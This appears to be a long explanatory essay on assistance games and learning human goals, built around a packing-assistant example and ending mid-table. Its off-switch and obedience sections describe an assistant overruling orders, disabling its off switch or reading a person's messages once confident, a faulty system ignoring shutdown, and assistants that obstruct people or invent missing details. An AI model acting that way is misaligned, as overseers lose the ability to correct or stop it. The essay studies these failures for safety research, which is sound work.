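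The packing assistant can use the same method. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.62 for speed and 0.38 for care, and the person rejects its proposal to pack a plate bare. With both betas at 2 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the rejection itself raises the weight of care to 0.50. The person's choice to reject when they could have accepted raises it a little further, to 0.54.

### What the explanations changed

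Yuan and colleagues compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the best for saving time. The third saw the routes, the brief reasons and a full explanation of how each route would set back other goals and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

To measure agreement, they ranked the four goals by weight and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of all pairs of goals are in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%.

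| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did people's picture of the scouts' estimate improve during the game? | no | yes | yes, and it was the most accurate |
| Average playing time, in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned by the same method in all three groups, so explanations could help them only by changing which routes people accepted. The gain from 0.2 to 0.4 is therefore good evidence that people correct an assistant better when they know why it proposes something. The advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end.

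How well the scouts learned did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, but people given full explanations understood the scouts better. Every other round, Yuan and colleagues asked people to set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. From halfway through the game, the full-explanation group's answers were significantly more accurate than those of both other groups. People who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end, after about 15 rounds, than at the beginning.

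Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the better picture didn't lead to better teaching. People may have been too busy with the map and three scouts to use the extra detail. Or, with only eight possible answers, a rough idea of the scouts' goals may have been enough to pick the right one. If the second reason is correct, full explanations would be more useful to someone who can reply in words or edit the estimate directly. In this game, they took ten minutes of people's time and did little to help the scouts. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups either, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

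The experiment left out much of what makes real values hard to learn. The researchers gave participants their weights and let them look at the weights throughout, so nobody had to work out what they wanted, and nobody changed their mind. The scouts started with the correct list of four goals and the correct rule for combining them, a weighted sum. The researchers excluded 13 people whose alignment scores were outliers, which may have made the groups look more consistent than they were. Because every group played with scouts that used both learning steps, the results don't show whether the second step helped.

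### Questions that mislead the person

The scouts always proposed the plan that looked best on their current estimate. Active learning usually makes the proposal whose answer should yield the most information, but Yuan and colleagues point out that this is often the one the scouts are least sure about, and it can make them seem confused. Proposing the plan that looks best shows the person what the scouts have understood. If the main goal is to investigate the suspicious devices and all three routes avoid them, the person sees the mistake at once.

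The disadvantage is that the scouts learn little from proposing a correct plan. If they expect the plan to be accepted with probability 0.9, an acceptance moves their estimate only a ninth as far as a rejection would.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, look for a compromise between questions that inform the robot and questions that show the person what it has learned. In their example, a robot arm has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them, so it shows the person two ways of doing the job and asks which is better. The most informative pair contrasts a low path that stacks the dishes with a high one that never comes down to stack them. The person's answer will settle the height, but they may conclude that the robot hasn't learned where to stack the dishes either.

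A robot that cares only about being understood would stack the dishes both times and vary the height along the way. The person would then see that only the height is in doubt. But if both paths have the same average height, the answer teaches the robot nothing. A better pair stacks the dishes both times, with one path low throughout and the other starting high. To find such pairs, the robot chooses the question $Q$ that maximises

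$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

Here $I$ is how much the robot expects to learn about the reward parameters from the answer $q$, and $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability the person would assign, after seeing the question, to what the robot has actually learned. To estimate this probability, the robot assumes that people treat a feature as settled if it is the same in both options and as open if it differs. The number $\lambda$ sets how much being understood counts. As the robot learns, $I$ shrinks, so its questions increasingly serve to show the person what it knows.

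In one in-person study, ten people taught a robot to sort cups, but the researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen only to gain information, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences involved. When the combined method chose the questions, participants correctly identified the preference the robot had not learned.

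The same ten people taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but with purely informative questions they answered all 12 and still didn't trust the robot to start. Although the group was small, the difference matters in practice because learning from as few answers as possible saves no effort if the person can't tell when to stop. In an earlier study, ten other people rated what the two robots learned about equally, so showing people what the robot had learned did not noticeably slow its learning.

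A robot that can talk has the simpler option of naming the features it is unsure about. In a user study with a real robot arm, *Robots That Know What to Ask* found that people gave more informative demonstrations after the robot did this than after they watched it act or received no guidance.

### Examples of what the assistant would do

An assistant can also show the person how it would behave in situations chosen to make its goals clear. Huang, Held and colleagues tried this with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017). A car alone on a motorway stays in its lane at a steady speed whatever its priorities. But when it merges next to another car, it must either speed up and go in front or brake and go in behind, and its choice shows how it trades safety against speed.

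This reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, because the person infers the machine's reward function from its behaviour. One well-chosen example was enough for a perfect observer, because no other candidate reward function would have produced exactly that path. People can't distinguish paths so finely, so the researchers tried several models of an imprecise observer. In the most successful one, the person rules out a reward function only if its best path looks clearly different from the one the car took.

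Participants were tested on six new situations, picking the car's path from four options in each. Those who had seen examples chosen for an imprecise observer did significantly better than those who had seen the single example chosen for a perfect observer, but not significantly better than those who had seen random situations. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

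How well people did depended on whether they had seen both of the things the car might do. Those who had only seen it merge in front of another car took this for a rule, and did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues made sure the examples covered every type of behaviour, their method did significantly better than showing random situations, though only just (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The packing assistant should therefore show the person a saucepan it would leave bare as well as a glass it would wrap. If it shows only the glass, the person may expect it to wrap the saucepan too and correct a mistake it wasn't going to make.

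Examples work better if the assistant checks what the person has learned from them. The method in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) tests the person after each short lesson, updates an estimate of what they believe about the agent's reward function, and chooses more examples to teach what they missed.

### When the person has to guess what the assistant believes

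Most theory avoids this difficulty by assuming, as Fisac and colleagues did, that the person can tell what the assistant believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its simulated person has to estimate the robot's belief from the robot's actions.

The person starts with 100 guesses, called particles, about what the robot might believe. After each round, they update every guess using the robot's own learning rule. They then give more weight to guesses that make the robot's latest action likely and draw a new set of 100 from them in proportion to those weights.

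In the packing example, suppose the person thinks the assistant's belief in "care first" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant wraps a plate whenever that belief is above 0.5, so seeing it wrap one rules out every value below 0.5 and leaves the rest equally likely. The person still can't tell whether the belief is 0.59 or 0.99 without asking the assistant or seeing what it does after contrary evidence.

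The algorithm did better than three alternatives in simulations of a kitchen and a grid. In the kitchen, the robot assigned a higher probability to the person's true preference, and in the larger kitchens it also earned the most reward. No real people took part, and it seems doubtful that anyone would keep track of 100 guesses while cooking. At a beta of 1, the simulated person's estimate took about 260 steps to settle close to the robot's actual belief.

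Raising beta to 10 cut this to about 80 steps, but the robot ended up less confident of the true preference than at a beta of 5. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person takes fewer actions that teach the robot about their preference. At a beta of 0.5, the person acted too randomly for either partner to learn much. The person can therefore know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about them, and although this shows them the value gap, they still need some way to close it.

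### Summaries that the person can edit

The most direct way to correct an assistant's estimate of a person's goals is to let the person change it, which requires an estimate they can read. A language model may represent a film by thousands of numbers, and a choice between two films doesn't show which differences mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model list reasons for choosing either film in many pairs, then group the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour. Their method matches each dimension to a direction in the numbers, so that a weight on that direction corresponds to a statement the user can check.

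In two experiments, one on films and one on moral dilemmas, people made 20 choices each. After every choice, some of them saw three statements about what the model had inferred. They could either keep or remove each statement, or move it along a five-point scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip something to loving it. The model then looked for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \sigma\left((2y_t - 1)\, u_t \cdot \theta\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

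The sum measures how badly the weights fit the person's choices. It uses the Boltzmann model for two options again, where $y_t$ records which option the person chose, $u_t$ is the difference between the two on the ten dimensions, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and the term with $\mu$ pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the weights implied by the person's edits. The table shows, in percentage points, how each step changed the model's accuracy on unseen choices.

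| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements that people kept or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding statements that people moved along a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from the named dimensions, before anyone had made edits. Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the model had little other information, and their advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of the session. Editing therefore suits an assistant that helps someone pack for one evening better than one that has worked with them for years.

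In every group that gave feedback on the statements, people preferred the summary based on their edits to one based on their choices alone. This was true even of people who kept or removed statements about films, whose edits hadn't made the model any more accurate. A person's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it is right. The comparison is imperfect, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy after retuning how much the edits counted. Participants had judged summaries made with the original settings, which gave the edits too much weight.

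Chatbots already offer a rougher version of this. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores a memory when the user asks it to or when it infers that something may be useful later. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that users of such platforms can read and delete stored memories, but that a model can also infer goals and interests users never stated. A list of memories may therefore omit the inferences that most need checking.

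The users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to decide what the assistant stores and to see how the stored information affects its answers. They found inferred information especially hard to manage. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators require developers to make memories, including inferred preferences, easy to find and edit, rather than burying the controls deep in a settings menu. This would help people who go looking for a mistake, but an assistant that is about to act on a doubtful inference should show it to the person first, without being asked.

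Editing also has a weakness, because people tend to work from the draft they are given. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example in which an assistant has wrongly inferred that a user likes a question-and-answer format. The user edits the draft to suit young children but leaves the questions and answers in place. Learning from the edited text would then reinforce the assistant's mistake.

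The same could happen with a summary. Suppose the packing assistant shows the person "You care more about safety than speed". They agree, because it is true, and don't think to add that they need the breakfast plates in the morning. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, they couldn't have added it to the summary, because people could only change statements about dimensions the model already had. An empty line under the last statement would at least invite the person to mention the plates.

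## Deciding when to act, ask or defer

The packing assistant could simply ask, "Do you want the plates wrapped?" One answer could tell it more than several corrections, but the person has to stop what they are doing to give it. A question is worth asking if the expected gain from knowing the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption:

$$\text{value of asking} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid o] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)] \;-\; \text{cost}$$

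Here $o$ runs over the possible answers and $a$ over the assistant's actions. The first term is the value the assistant expects if it hears the answer before acting, and the second is the value it expects if it acts on its best guess now.

After one correction, the assistant's belief in care first is 0.59. Wrapping the next plate is worth 0.8 if care first is the goal and 0.2 if it isn't, or 0.55 on average. An assistant that knew the goal would get 0.80 either way, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers that value by less than 0.25. This limit is 0.18 before any correction, when the assistant is 70% sure of speed first, and 0.10 after two corrections, when its belief in care first is 0.83. The first correction raises the limit because it leaves the assistant less sure of the goal.

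These limits are for a single plate. With twenty plates to go, the answer could be worth up to 5, minus the value of what the assistant would have learned from corrections anyway, so the assistant should ask early. The answer is worth less if the person gives it carelessly. If they answer only as reliably as they pack, at a beta of 2, the limit after one correction falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

### Choosing the question

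One common way to choose is by information gain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates a question by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the user's true goal. The gain is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits (1 for a coin toss, 0 for certainty):

$$I(\theta; o) = H(o) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(o \mid \theta)\right]$$

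The first entropy is high when the assistant can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would hesitate over the answer whatever their goals. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the assistant can't predict.

Suppose the assistant can ask whether to wrap a plate or leave it bare, or whether to use one sheet of paper or two, where the second sheet trades 0.1 of speed for 0.1 of care. The assistant can hardly predict either answer. But at a beta of 2, the person gives the answer that fits their goal 77% of the time for the first question and only 53% for the second, because they barely care about one sheet of paper. The first question yields 0.21 bits of information and the second 0.003. An assistant that asked the question whose answer it was least sure of would narrowly choose the second.

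Some questions are hard to answer for reasons that this formula leaves out. Nobody has a ready number for "How much do you value speed compared with care?" To answer "Anything else I should know?", the person has to think of breakfast before they see the breakfast plates, and realise that the assistant hasn't thought of it.

Information can also be useless. Finding out whether the person's weight on care is 0.7 or 0.9 might yield a full bit, but the assistant would wrap the plate in both cases. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure what a missing fact does to the decision. In one of their 43 planning tasks, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. Its records don't show that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. To put a number on this, a solver computes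 the regret of not knowing a fact $h$:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \text{without } h),\ \ell(x; \text{with } h)\}$$

The loss $\ell$ of a plan $x$ ranges from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The regret is the largest loss that the safest plan could still have. Unlike the expected gain, it can be calculated without probabilities.

The regret from not knowing a fact depends on what else the agent knows. For the return time of vehicle 1, regret falls from 0.353 when the agent knows only the records to 0.007 when it knows every other missing fact. For a 25-minute limit on rides, it rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that ranks its questions only at the start will therefore ask some that no longer matter and skip others that have become important.

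### The off switch

Sometimes the assistant already has a plan and only needs to decide whether to let the person veto it. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent a veto, since it can't achieve the objective if someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that is unsure of the objective would leave its off switch enabled.

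Suppose the packing assistant wants to take a box of old crockery to a charity shop. It thinks this is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because the person wants to be rid of the box, and −12 with probability 0.4, because they want to keep it. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the switch. Going ahead is worth

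$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$$

A person who never makes a mistake allows the trip when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The difference, 4.8, is exactly the expected loss that the person prevents. In general, if $U$ is the value of the plan and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows it, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

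Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant's incentive to let a person switch it off is never negative when the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The assistant leaves the switch alone without being programmed to, because a press is evidence that the plan was bad. If lightning could press the switch at random, a press would not be evidence about the plan, and the assistant would have reason to protect itself from lightning.

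People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong call at rate $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 12\,e = 6 - 10.8e$$

Waiting is better than going ahead as long as $e$ is below 0.44. At 0.5, the person's decision is no better than chance, and waiting is worth 0.6, half as much as going ahead.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The Boltzmann model captures this. If the assistant's belief about $U$ also follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

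$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value, and $C$ is the event that they overrule the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and the person's judgement. The second is what overruling would cost if it happened at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool: the car knows what it should do and the passenger doesn't, so nobody should give the toddler a big red off switch.

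Making an assistant as unsure as possible makes it less useful, because it waits for approval of everything or can't tell which plan to propose. In simulations, the person and assistant together did best when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and extra doubt did more harm when there were more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches much the same conclusion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a person of limited rationality, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

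### Obeying the order or the inferred goal

Orders raise the same problem as the switch. Suppose the person has wrapped two plates, so the assistant's belief in care first is 0.83, and then says "leave that one bare" about a breakfast plate. If the assistant treats the order as one more choice at a beta of 2, its belief falls to 0.59. Wrapping still looks better on average, so the assistant disobeys the order and wraps the plate.

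*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that such disobedience can be right. In the model, the person orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. A robot that acts on its average estimate of what the person wants does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys. It does strictly better unless the person always gives the best order, because it can average out the person's mistakes over many orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. With a more erratic person, the gain is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

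The proof requires the robot's model of the person to be correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model was missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. The packing assistant has no feature for reach, so it mistakes a sensible order about breakfast for a slip. Adding irrelevant features made the simulated robot more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. These results are a good argument for including a feature when the designer is unsure about it.

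How the robot estimates the person's weights also matters. A robot that ignores its prior and picks the weights that best explain the orders will follow the person's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order best. A wrong beta doesn't affect its choices, because it changes only the size of the estimated weights, not their direction. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its belief, is not guaranteed to follow that first order, and a wrong beta can change its choices.

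Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their robot always obeys the first ten orders, and checks for each whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If they often wouldn't have, the robot's features can't account for what the person wants, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

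The check would not have protected the breakfast plates, because it examines each order separately and only the combination looks odd. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse case, in which the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. For example, if the assistant treats clean packing paper and inky newspaper as the same thing, it could predict every choice perfectly while watching the person wrap plates, then wrap everything in newspaper once the trial period is over.

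### When the assistant stops needing the person

The incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, so it should shrink as the assistant learns. The charity-shop example shows how quickly this happens. The last column gives the highest error rate at which waiting is still better than going ahead.

| Probability that the trip is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Tolerable error rate |
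|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.012 |

An assistant that is 99% sure will overrule anybody who makes the wrong call more than about once in 80 decisions.

An assistant may disable its off switch even while it is unsure what the person wants. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources could change the result. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so waiting for their decision is worth 4.92. If the assistant could find out for certain what they want by reading their messages, it would do better to disable the switch, read the messages and decide for itself, which would be worth 6.

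Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. A machine that is unsure of its true objective might accept shutdown because people know something about that objective that it doesn't, but it can usually do better by observing people to learn the objective. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so asking people which colour they prefer wouldn't change its plan to make paperclips.

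Defenders of the approach reply that if the assistant has learned what the person wants, it will do that, and nobody needs the switch. Even an assistant that has learned the person's goals can have reason to defer, though, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't, such as that the charity shop has closed.

The first reply holds only if the learning ends at the right goal, which is impossible if that goal was never among the possibilities. People who worry about this want an off switch because they don't trust the learning, so a switch that works only when the learning has gone well is of little use to them. Defenders can answer that the set of possible goals should be wider, and the finding about extra features supports them, but nobody knows how to tell when the set is wide enough.

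An error can remove a system's incentive to defer even if the system has not become more confident. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and another worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The second action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system computes $2 + 52\theta$. It then calculates a higher value for the second action than for the safe one whatever $\theta$ is, so no order can change its choice. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the system also calculates a higher value for carrying on than for shutting down. The person loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which outweighs everything they could gain in the others.

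If the programmers hard-code the shutdown, the person can order the safe action and then press the button if the system disobeys. The person's payoff is 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, which averages 0.9. Hard-coding the shutdown fails if the system can take a route on which the button doesn't work, and tuning the reward doesn't reliably prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system switch itself off. A reward that exactly compensates for shutdown works only if avoiding the button leaves the system worse off. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

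*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports keeping the off switch separate from an AI's goals. It proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every setting where it can switch itself off or tamper with its reward.

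This compromise has little downside for an ordinary assistant. The assistant can use its belief to decide how to pack and whether a question is worth asking, but it must always stop when told to and get permission before anything leaves the house. In the table, the rule adds at most the trouble of asking when the assistant is right to be 99% sure. Without the rule, an assistant that is wrongly 99% sure could lose the person's crockery.

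### Whether language models ask

Language models often fail to ask for clarification even when they could recognise the need. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but otherwise rarely mention it. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which agents made up missing details that a tool needed instead of asking for them, and in which ten models asked too little and got worse as the conversation went on. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped models when requirements were complete, but did not reliably improve their questions when requirements were ambiguous.

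Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how much this hurts performance. They put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where a pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

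| | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the coding tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These rates somewhat exaggerate the problem, because one missed gap fails the whole task. An agent that resolves each gap with probability 0.61 will resolve every gap in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is the fairer measure, and it is still poor. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better, especially since Trinh and colleagues and *Asking What Matters* (2026) have shown that developers can train models to ask better questions.

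Asking everything at the start wouldn't have worked either. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not look at the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that operate a computer. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's success rate from 58% to 68%. The rate was 73% on a second attempt if a simulated user had explained what went wrong, and 65% if GPT-5 was told only that the first attempt had failed.

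Asking more clarifying questions doesn't help if they are the wrong questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a strategy that relied heavily on clarification made conversations about twice as long on two sets of ambiguous questions. Models made fewer wrong assumptions, but they repeated themselves and asked irrelevant questions, and their accuracy fell by four to five percentage points.

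Tang and colleagues give the most direct evidence that models choose their questions badly. Four frontier models discovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not affect it. The models chose questions by topic, and whether an answer could change the plan had little influence on what they asked. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

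People often leave out information the agent needs. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent's plan was wrong, their replies omitted the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Most tests of clarification use simulated users, so they probably overstate how well agents would do with real people.

Agents still do much better when they ask questions. On the Upwork jobs in *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements. The instructions told every agent to clarify critical details, so the study tests how well a model asks but not whether it would ask unprompted.

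Agents look better in records of real use than on the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted 5% of its turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, and new users in roughly 20%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

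The two kinds of evidence are compatible because benchmark designers choose tasks that an agent can't finish without asking, while most everyday tasks don't require it. Anthropic's data also can't show which questions the agent should have asked but didn't, and the company warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which is a reasonable guide to what an agent should ask about.

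In 35% of cases where Claude Code stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted it, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions presumably gave the agent information it should have asked for.

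## Training assistants to help with goals they cannot see

The formulas for asking and waiting work for a few plates, but nobody could write out every decision an assistant faces while helping to build a house or a program. A developer can instead simulate many people with different goals, hide the goals from the assistant, and reward it for how well the work turns out by each person's standards. The assistant can then learn when to guess, ask or act, as long as the simulated people behave like real ones.

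During practice, a fixed human model plays the person. This simplifies the assistance game, because the person becomes part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' kitchen, and only the assistant has decisions to make. If $\pi_H$ is the human model, the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability

$$P(s' \mid s, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

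The goal $\theta$ stays fixed and hidden, which leaves an ordinary POMDP without the rulebooks that made the full game so large.

It is still a hard planning problem, because the best action depends on the assistant's belief about the person's goal, and a good plan has to allow for what the assistant will learn from the person's later actions. In the packing example, that belief is a single number, but with enough possible goals, the assistant couldn't list them all, let alone keep a probability for each.

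### Building from a blueprint that only the person sees

Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game to have this difficulty. A person and an assistant build a house in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten types of block, including air. Players can move, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although the rules forbid most of them at any given moment. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the person's actions. If all $10^{400}$ possible houses were equally likely, it would take about 1,300 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. But real houses have floors, roofs and level walls, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

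The partners jointly earn a point for every change the house needs and lose one for every change someone will have to undo. Leaving aside what it might learn, the assistant should therefore place a block only if it is more than 50% sure the block belongs there.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to high reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but when the house was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. The score is noisy because it reflects the person's moves as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. The clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points.

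Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise and helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by keeping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. A packing assistant with this reward might hide the paper from the person and wrap every plate itself.

### Guessing the house, then planning

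PPO has to learn to guess the house and to act on the guess, all from one noisy score. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero knows the rules and can work out what each move leads to. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a goal it can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts both. It reads the history of the game so far and has four outputs:

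| Output | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what the assistant should do next | the choices that the tree search made |
| Value | the reward still to come | the reward that followed in practice games |
| Goal | which block belongs at each position | the true house, which the simulator knows |
| Person's action | what the person will do next | what the human model did |

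Before each move in training, the assistant runs many short simulations:

1. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$
where $h$ is the history, $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations with that action, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried it. The second term favours actions that the policy $\pi$ recommends but the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how much this counts.
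2. It draws the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the points for both moves by averaging over the houses it considers possible. For the person's move, it uses its belief after seeing the move, because somebody who places a block has probably shown where one belongs.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, estimates the remaining reward with the value output, and uses the total to update $Q$ for every action along the way.

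The assistant then favours the action it tried most often. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the results on 1,000 games with new houses and a human model that imitates real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

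The search matters because it gives the policy good moves to copy during training. The trained assistant did just as well with the search switched off, so its lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computing time during the game. Memory was essential. In a separate test, a version of the network without it built nothing useful, which is expected because all the evidence about the goal lies in the person's earlier moves.

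### Who should play the person

An assistant trained this way learns to suit its practice partner, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight partners. Two were reinforcement learning programs trained to build the house well. Three imitated recordings of five people building 18 houses in total, half alone and half with an experienced player's help. One learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search from an imitator's predictions to find moves that earn points but that a person might plausibly make.

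The table shows the two reinforcement learners and, for the other models, the versions trained on all the recordings. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what real people do next when they build alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
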